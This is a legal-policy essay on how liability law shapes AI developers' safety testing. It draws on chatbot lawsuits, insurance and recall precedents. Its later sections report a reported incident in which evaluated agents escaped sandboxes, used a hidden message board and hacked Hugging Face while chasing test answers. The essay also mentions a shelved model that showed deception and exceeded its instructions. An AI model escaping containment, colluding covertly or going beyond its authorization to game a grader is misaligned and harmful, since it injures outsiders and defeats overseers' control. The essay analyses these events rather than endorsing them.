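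Under negligence, the developer must also consider whether a jury would find its choice careless. If juries always find open release careless and find hosting careless 10% of the time, expected damages are $2 million for open release and $1.2 million for hosting, so hosting becomes cheaper. But open release is cheaper if juries find it careless less than 60% of the time, which they might well do because open models help science and competition. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, though he warned that this could change.

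Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers show what the model is capable of, a legal disadvantage that these numbers don't include.

Strict liability gives a developer more reason than negligence does to avoid evidence that its model causes harm, because proof of causation is enough to make it pay. Negligence gives it more reason to avoid evidence of what it knew, because that evidence helps a jury decide whether it was careless. Such evidence could still hurt a developer under strict liability, since juries could award punitive damages and tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

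He also warns that a company that learns it has caused a ruinous harm may gamble on a risky new project before the case reaches judgment, because it expects to lose everything unless the project earns enough to save it. For an AI developer, that could mean racing even faster to build a more powerful model.

### When ignorance doesn't protect a developer

Wagner's argument concerns injuries that appear years later and have many possible causes. She acknowledged that it may not apply when an injury appears immediately or when a rare disease can be traced to one substance. Many chatbot cases resemble these exceptions. The Raines can quote what ChatGPT told their son, so OpenAI would have gained little by never testing how it talked to suicidal teenagers. Outsiders can also test a chatbot in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a suspected carcinogen.

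The argument is much stronger when a model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, because the victims have no transcript. It is also stronger when a developer uses a model only internally, because outsiders can't test it.

A developer can be negligent for not knowing about a hazard, as when it skips a test that its competitors run. Some judges will then relax the rules on proving causation, which brings the developer closer to the 40% threshold in the example. But the plaintiff must be able to name the test that the developer should have run. No customary test exists for a new hazard, so negligence law does the least to encourage research on dangers that developers poorly understand.

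Testing can also be a good defense. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had done state-of-the-art mental health testing before release, that GPT-4o had passed, and that a public scorecard showed the results. A company needs records to make that defense. But the defense is strongest when the model passed its tests, so a self-interested developer might run many tests for known dangers and avoid exploratory ones that could reveal something worse.

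State disclosure laws make it harder to keep test results secret, but they can also discourage testing, because a developer that has to publish what it learns about catastrophic risk has one more reason not to look for it. Wagner (2004) argued that existing regulation often did not require companies to assess the harm they might do, and then imposed more regulation on companies that assessed it anyway.

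*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. It cites nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could have this effect. It also cites aviation, where strict documentation rules reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. But aviation software developers have to document their work whether or not the results help them in court, so the example is better support for requiring records than for the claim that companies will choose to keep them.

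### What AI lawsuits show so far

There is little direct evidence of how the fear of lawsuits has affected AI testing, but the Raine case shows that a company's own records can strengthen a lawsuit against it. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's monitoring scores and published test results.

But the plaintiffs in the same lawsuits also fault OpenAI for testing too little. Ramakrishnan cites seven complaints alleging that the company rushed GPT-4o to market. In one of them, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that Microsoft approved the release "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated." The Raines attribute the rush to competition with Google rather than to a wish to avoid creating evidence.

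A general counsel could reasonably conclude from these cases that the company should test more, or be more careful about what it writes down. The filings don't show how developers have responded. A decision not to run a test leaves few traces, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that this never happens.

### Cyberattack investigations without written reports

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that lawyers can prevent a company from learning about its own failures. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about what happens after a company suffers a cyberattack. The company often puts an outside lawyer in charge. The lawyer then hires the technical investigators, because courts may treat work done to assist a lawyer or prepare for a lawsuit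 as confidential.

To strengthen that claim to confidentiality, the interviewees said, lawyers often limit which employees can see the conclusions and tell investigators not to recommend better defenses. Some lawyers insist on investigators who don't know the client's network well. Lawyers also increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that lawyers advise investigators not to write down the steps needed to fix the problem, and that lawyers' involvement slows the response. The two studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

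Lawyers' fears that an expert's findings will be disclosed in litigation are realistic. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* recounts a case against the law firm Clark Hill in which a federal court refused to keep an expert's analysis of a data breach confidential. A cautious lawyer could conclude from the ruling that it is safest not to have a report written.

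The comparison fits AI incidents better than routine testing. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the developer's lawyers have the same reason to discourage a frank written explanation. But lawyers are likely to meet more resistance before release, because engineers need written results to improve the model and the company may want to advertise them.

### Can insurers make developers test?

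An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to demand good tests. But a liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so it can also save money by making responsibility harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, say that this happened with cyberattacks. The lawyers that insurers provided to customers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, so the insurers struggled to learn which ones worked. They assessed customers with questionnaires and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with many AI risks.

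*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, and proposes that insurers run or require evaluations of AI agents and use the scores to set premiums, so that a good result saves the customer money. It also proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in the idea. A bad score would still raise the premium, so developers would have a reason to avoid optional tests. The scheme works better if the insurer requires the same tests of every customer.

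Insurance can encourage testing only if insurers are willing to cover AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they owned jointly. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with a captive, an insurer that it owned alone. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care how well the others test.

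### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how the main proposals would work for the hypothetical flaw. It gives the developer's average cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest lawful choice in bold.

| Rule | Don't test | Test, and fix any flaw | Test, and release anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | **2** | 8 | 38 |
| Triple damages if the developer didn't test | **6** | 8 | 38 |
| Mandatory testing | Illegal | **8** | 38 |
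| Courts can't see test results | **2** | 8 | 4 |
| Mandatory testing, and courts can't see the results | Illegal | 8 | **4** |

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. However, a victim has to win before any penalty applies, and the developer's ignorance makes winning harder. In the example, even triple damages are too low, because the award would have to be more than four times the harm. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) addresses the cause more directly, arguing that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

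The law could require developers to test and have independent auditors check the results. Requiring the test works in the example because a developer that has found the flaw would rather fix it than face punitive damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could fully remove the incentive to avoid knowledge, so he ultimately favors requiring investigation and giving independent experts or officials the power to check it. In 2024 he had written that detailed regulation of AI development might be premature. Ball objects that a central regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Audits can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that serious safety problems persisted beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Trout and colleagues would accredit auditors, which might make them more competent but would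 not by itself make them independent of the developers that pay them.

**Confidential incident reporting.** Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. The database would let engineers learn from one another's failures without handing evidence to plaintiffs. But secrecy also removes pressure on a company to act on what it learns. In the last row of the table, the developer tests, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, because no jury will see the results. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest a compromise for cyberattacks, in which the investigation stays confidential but the company must disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' candid discussions but require the developer to hand over its test results.

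Ball proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers could not be sued in tort when customers misuse their models. They could therefore study misuse without creating evidence against themselves, but victims would lose a source of compensation. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, which could encourage better methods. Developers could also pick the most lenient certifier, so he includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers. Kierans and colleagues prefer certification by a federal body, with a cap on liability like the one for American nuclear plants.

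Certification would be voluntary, which limits its effect. In the example, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay only $2 million in damages, so it would not spend $8 million on testing and repairs to avoid them. Certification would appeal most to developers that already expect to lose lawsuits, and least to those already protected by not knowing about hazards. Ball's proposal would also protect developers only from liability for misuse by customers. He thinks a developer should probably remain liable if a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers, so having evidence that a model might do that would still be legally risky, even for a certified developer.

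## Whether lawsuits change what firms build

Legal doctrine can shape AI safety only if lawsuits change what developers build. The usual evidence that they do is that a company announces a new feature a few weeks after a family sues it. But by then the company is usually also dealing with reporters, legislators and worried customers, any of whom could have prompted the feature.

The case that a lawsuit caused a safeguard is stronger when more of these conditions hold:

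1. The safeguard appears after the suit.
2. It addresses the harm described in the complaint.
3. Companies that face no such suit don't add it.
4. Publicity, a new statute or customer demand doesn't explain it equally well.

Snapchat's speed filter offers fairly good evidence that a lawsuit can change what a firm builds. The filter let users mark a photo with how fast they were moving, and Snap kept it for years while critics blamed it for car crashes. In May 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the parents of two boys who had died in a crash to sue over the filter's design, and Snap removed it the next month. The bad publicity was old and no new statute required the change, so the ruling is the most likely cause. Snap said hardly anyone used the filter, so it lost little by removing it. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats the case as an early crack in the "liability wall"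 that has long protected software companies.

The conditions can also miss real effects. In June 2022, five months before programmers sued, GitHub gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, an option to block suggestions that matched public code. That suit can't have prompted the filter, but GitHub may well have expected to be sued. The third condition has a similar weakness, because a suit against one company can worry its competitors into adding the same safeguard.

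### Guardrails for protected text

Authors began suing OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023. Music publishers sued Anthropic that October, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December. In June 2024, record companies sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio. That August, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4o, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In it, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content and had built filters to block music in the model's spoken answers. The filters addressed the kind of harm alleged in the June lawsuits, although those lawsuits were against other companies.

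Microsoft has explicitly linked such filters to legal risk. In September 2023 it promised to defend business customers against copyright suits over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided the customers had used the built-in guardrails and filters. The other explanations for the filters are weak. Customer demand played a part, but those customers wanted protection from lawsuits, and ordinary users would mostly prefer a chatbot that recites the song. No American statute required the filters, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers agree to reduce infringing outputs, came out only in July 2025.

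A comparison between companies gives some further support. In their 2025 extraction tests, Ahmed and colleagues needed a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini or Grok. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were defending prominent suits over their chatbots' outputs. Authors had apparently not yet sued xAI, which makes Grok, and their main case against Google concerned training. This pattern is consistent with suits over outputs leading firms to build guardrails on outputs. However, four companies is a small sample, and the same pattern would appear if Anthropic and OpenAI were simply more cautious about everything.

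A year after authors sued it, Meta released Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized far more of a Harry Potter book than Llama 1 had. But Judge Chhabria found that Llama would output only short snippets of the plaintiffs' books. Lawsuits seem to have made developers control what their models output, with no visible effect on what the weights store.

The stipulation in *Concord v. Anthropic* is the most direct evidence, since it requires Anthropic to maintain its lyrics guardrails. But Anthropic already had these guardrails, so the stipulation doesn't show why the company first built them.

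### Safeguards for minors

Character.AI announced its suicide-hotline pop-up on the day Megan Garcia sued. The company said it had added the pop-up recently, after six months of extra investment in safety. The filing can't have caused work that was already finished, but the company may have expected a claim, since Garcia's son had died eight months earlier.

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and said the work was already under way. That claim is believable, even though a defendant has reason to make it, because OpenAI had acknowledged three weeks before the suit that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusions or emotional dependency. The suit probably had more effect on how quickly OpenAI acted and what it announced than on whether it acted.

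Several other things happened during the same two months of 2025:

| Date | Pressure on chatbot companies |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Reuters reveals that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children |
| August 25 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| August 26 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| September 11 | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children |
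| September 16 | Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testify in the Senate |
| October 13 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |

OpenAI's measures resemble what the Raines wanted. In their complaint, they asked for age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI built some version of the first three but not the fourth, which would have interfered most with the product. However, regulators and legislators were also asking for similar protections.

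Companies that faced no such suit also acted. In late August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. It was responding to the Reuters story and a Senate inquiry, and apparently no family had sued it over a chatbot-related death. Anthropic, which doesn't allow minors to use Claude, introduced software that December to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and show users where to get help. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

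Lawsuits can contribute to publicity and statutes, though, and so change a product without any judge ruling on the case. Much of the press coverage came from the complaints, and Garcia campaigned for the California law. Ramakrishnan observes that legislatures have mostly aimed their new AI liability statutes at the kinds of harm that plaintiffs allege, such as suicides that chatbots encouraged.

The choice of doctrine matters less if lawsuits change products through publicity rather than the threat of liability. If Character.AI changed its app because of headlines, Garcia might have achieved as much with a consumer protection claim as with a product liability claim, or even with a claim that the judge later dismissed. The burden of proof and the size of the damages would then have little influence on engineers, because the company would build whatever reassured parents and senators.

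### Patients who cannot sue

A better test would compare people who can sue with similar people who can't. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) makes this comparison using the US Military Health System. Active-duty service members cannot sue active-duty doctors for malpractice when they are treated on a military base. Their families and military retirees can, and anyone in the system can sue if a civilian hospital treated them.

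Simply comparing military with civilian hospitals would be misleading, because the hospitals differ in other ways. The researchers removed that difference by looking at patients who can sue in both places:

Effect of immunity = (*S*<sub>base</sub> − *S*<sub>civilian</sub>) − (*O*<sub>base</sub> − *O*<sub>civilian</sub>)

Here *S* is average spending on service members and *O* is average spending on the others. Suppose treating a service member costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 at a civilian hospital, while treating one of the others costs $9,500 and $10,000. Treatment on base then saves $1,000 for service members and $500 for the others, so immunity accounts for the $500 difference, or 5% of the civilian hospital cost.

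Those figures are invented, but the 5% matches what Frakes and Gruber found in records from 2003 to 2013. As a second check, they studied the closure of base hospitals, which moved many service members to hospitals they could sue, and got about the same result. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue. The researchers found no evidence that these patients had worse outcomes, but they did not consider this finding conclusive.

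This is strong evidence that liability changes what professionals do, but it also suggests that the change may not help anyone. The result may not apply to all doctors, since military doctors are more often on salary and service members are healthier than most patients. It applies even less well to AI developers. A doctor who orders another scan can usually bill for it and gains evidence of having been careful, whereas a developer that runs another hazard evaluation pays for it and may create evidence against itself.

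Nobody has run a comparable study of AI, and it would be difficult because a developer usually gives everyone the same model. If a developer makes a chatbot safer because it fears American juries, users in countries where suing is much harder also get the safer chatbot, so they can't serve as a comparison group.

### Takedowns, recalls and data breaches

Copyright has a longer record of influencing software. Under a 1998 American statute, an online service avoids most liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that large copyright owners had automated their complaints and some services had automated the removals. In a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, 4.2% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work the sender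 said it infringed, which implies about 4.5 million such requests overall. The paper also found that 28.4% of requests raised clear questions about their validity.

Some of the services interviewed for the study had gone further than the statute required and installed filters. Others removed material they had doubts about, because a mistaken removal cost them much less than a lawsuit might. The study has no comparison group, and nearly all the sampled requests went to Google's search engine. Still, the industry built a process that closely follows the terms of the statute, which is hard to explain without the law. An AI developer has the same reason to make its copyright filter too strict, since a user who is refused a harmless quotation is unlikely to sue.

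Car recalls are the best-known example of lawsuits revealing a hidden danger. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against limits on lawsuits, summarizes Reynolds's *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (2017) in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019). Recalls that followed lawsuits were on average four times larger than other recalls, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects. These numbers don't show that the lawsuits caused the recalls. Lawyers look for defects that have hurt many people, so those recalls would probably have been larger anyway.

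Evidence from individual cases is more convincing. General Motors recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, after an expert working for a dead driver's family discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. The AI equivalent might be an undisclosed change to a model's training or safety rules, which outsiders would also struggle to find without a court's help.

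Two other works limit what one can conclude from recalls. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) doubt that recalls have had any demonstrable effect on overall vehicle safety. Ben-Shahar (2005) argues that the law weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn about the risks of products already in use. In his opening example, the drug company Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and the *Wall Street Journal* expected the withdrawal to "open the floodgates" to lawsuits. An AI developer that finds a fault in a model already on sale could also fear that withdrawing it would lead to lawsuits.

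Data breach lawsuits are the closest comparison in technology, and their results are discouraging. California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches in 2002, and class actions followed. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. In 2012 federal officials hoped that insurers would identify the best defenses and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers instead helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability, and did little to improve the companies' security. Congress turned to regulation in 2022, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

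Their history has no control group, so security might have been even worse without the lawsuits. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. He also points to workers' compensation laws, which made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, and Trout gives much of the credit to insurers' inspectors and engineers. But this evidence also relies on timing, over a much longer period. The fall starts more than a decade after the laws, and much else changed in American factories during those years.

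### Does product liability make products safer?

In a 2010 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. Product liability may therefore add little safety, while lawyers and courts take a large share of the money. The few statistical studies they found did not show that product liability had reduced accidents.

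The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky answered that Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators. Consumers often can't recognize a dangerous design, and agencies can be slow or short of money. Goldberg and Zipursky also pointed out that a lack of statistical proof doesn't show that liability has no effect. They see deterrence as only part of the purpose of product liability, which also lets injured people hold a manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell objected that this reply misrepresented them, because they wanted to judge liability product by product and had never proposed abolishing it for all widely sold products.

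The disagreement is largely about facts. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, says theory can only predict what incentives the law creates. Those predictions can also conflict. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones. If courts are biased against new kinds of risk, they may discourage products that are safer overall.

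Polinsky and Shavell's doubts have less force for AI than for cars, because few regulators set safety standards for models. Customers put pressure on developers, and a chatbot that encourages suicide gets worldwide attention. But market pressure is much weaker when a model attacks the computer of someone who isn't a customer. For those harms, Goldberg and Zipursky have the better case that liability could add pressure, if the victim can find out whom to sue.

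### Tests that no court has required

Developers also do safety work that no plaintiff has asked for. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). These failures are relevant to alignment, and nobody had claimed to be injured by the model.

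On the same day, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. OpenAI must have run the tests before Florida made its request, so the shared date is not evidence that the request prompted them.

OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is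 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a large expense for OpenAI because computing is its main cost.

Fear of future liability could explain part of this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that similar accidents were unforeseeable. Once its researchers had recorded that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, releasing it anyway would have risked punitive damages. But fear of liability explains the decision to shelve the model better than the decision to test it, since it can also discourage firms from running tests that might create such records.

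Reputation and politics are also plausible motives. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, amid growing pressure over misuse of their models. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. A company acting mainly for publicity would more likely have announced the decision itself.

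OpenAI also has a commercial motive to test for deception and unauthorized behavior. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Businesses want a persistent agent, but they won't trust one that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. Tests for these faults are partly ordinary quality control, so OpenAI would have reason to run them even if nobody could sue.

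Customers have much less reason to care how a model behaves before its release. OpenAI nevertheless tests models' alignment and monitors their behavior when its own staff use them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Conviction is a more natural explanation for this work, although the embarrassment over Hugging Face may be enough to explain it. Ball thinks that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If he is right, developers do most of their current work on catastrophic risk for some other reason.

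These motives would be easier to separate if they led to different decisions. Suppose a court ruled that developers are not liable for accidents during internal deployment. A company that monitored its models out of fear of liability would then have a reason to cut the 20% overhead, while one that did so from conviction, or to avoid another public embarrassment, would keep monitoring.

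## Which alignment failures each doctrine can reach

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the five doctrines because it is the best-documented case so far of an alignment-relevant harm to an outsider. It physically injured nobody and did not affect OpenAI's own customers, but it led OpenAI to add costly new monitoring.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Many copies of the models worked as agents in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used an internal software service as a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test.

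Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The hacking did not improve their scores. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but put finding a solution first, while a few others refused to take part.

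The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data," along with credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used accounts on four other online services. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

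OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and let testing resume, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

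OpenAI has since committed to stricter isolation and to automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. The monitoring covers all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

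### The five doctrines applied to the break-in

| Doctrine | Relevant facts | Who could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The agents copied test data | The data's author | Small provable loss |
| Privacy | The agents used people's login credentials | Account holders, regulators | Little personal data |
| Product liability | The main model was for internal use only | Probably nobody | No sale of that model |
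| Consumer protection | OpenAI made public claims about safety | States, some nonprofits | Linking the claims to the testing |
| Negligence | OpenAI missed warnings and left monitoring off | Hugging Face, other hacked services | Purely financial loss |

Copyright can protect test solutions, whether text or code, but the right to sue belongs to their owner, who need not be Hugging Face. An American owner also has to register a work before suing, and normally must have registered it before the infringement to claim statutory damages. The owner of a private dataset probably hasn't registered it. Even a successful claim would address only the copying, which was the least important part of the incident. Copyright law would not have applied if the agents had seized the same servers without copying protected material.

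**Privacy.** A login credential that belongs to an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, and the agents collected 14 working credentials that users had left exposed online. But a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen. The GDPR also normally gives a company that suffers a data breach 72 hours to notify its regulator, so Hugging Face, the victim, could have had a reporting duty before OpenAI knew that anything had happened.

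**Product liability.** OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the hacking, so a claim over that model fails because the doctrine requires a commercial product. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part, and a plaintiff could try to base a claim on that. OpenAI would answer that its customers get Sol with safeguards that it had switched off for the test. The new European directive would not help Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim under it.

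A state can bring a consumer protection claim without an injured customer. It can argue that OpenAI told the public it tested its models safely when it did not, or that the testing was an unfair practice regardless of what the company said. This doctrine fits best, mainly because it requires the least proof of harm.

**Negligence.** The evidence of breach is unusually strong. A plaintiff would not need an expert to propose a precaution, because OpenAI had already built its monitoring and was running it on much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

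OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack and could not have done so with those safeguards on. That reason does not extend to monitoring, since OpenAI could have monitored the agents without lowering their scores.

Hugging Face would have more trouble establishing a loss it could recover. Most of its costs probably came from investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, and a court could treat all of these as purely financial losses. The company would therefore have to argue that the agents damaged its property. In 2003 California's highest court rejected a claim by Intel over unwanted emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. That case concerned trespass, and running code on someone's servers is a far more serious intrusion than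 sending email. Still, if the servers worked normally throughout, a judge might find little physical damage to compensate.

Hugging Face would have a strong case under the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for models that act like human wrongdoers, because a break-in with stolen credentials very closely resembles what a human intruder would do.

### Who has sued, and who has not

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses and for the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the request as an alternative to a lawsuit. No claim or settlement appears to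 have become public since.

Delangue's request may well be worth more than a negligence claim. Damages would not provide the records he requested, which could help other companies defend themselves. But a private bargain sets no precedent, and the next victim may have less influence over OpenAI than the operator of a platform that much of the industry uses.

The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which on September 29 asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorization. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST seeks no damages and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack.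 It also lists other intrusions, including one into Australian government websites, as evidence that the agents will probably break out again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

The order LASST wants would give engineers a clear aim, because any new break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court, but it would let the company choose how to meet it. Judges are often reluctant to order a defendant simply to obey the law, so LASST may have to propose specific measures.

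California followed with a lawsuit on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. The state wants penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). It also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

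Courts can use public nuisance law to make defendants pay for prevention. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made former sellers of lead paint fund its removal from older homes, whether or not it had poisoned the people living there. Unlike lead paint that is still on a wall, the agents' break-in is over, so California needs to show a continuing danger. That is probably why it alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, as reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the Guardian's report of the suit does not explain what the 80 incidents were, so they may include very minor ones.

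OpenAI replied that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but the reply would be risky in a negligence case, because a danger that every lab knows about is foreseeable.

Bernard and Hendrix report that all eight states that sued in October cited OpenAI's admissions in raising concerns about rogue agents, and that Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If the court lets that count proceed, a state could challenge what a developer does with a model it has never released. Product liability offers no comparable claim, and a negligence plaintiff would have to wait for an injury.

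The states and LASST rely partly on what OpenAI disclosed. The company published a 37-page technical report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have been legally safer.

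### Computer-crime law and intent

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would probably have charged them under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The statute also lets some victims sue, and it defines their loss to include the cost of investigating an attack and restoring their systems, a kind of loss that negligence law tends to leave out.

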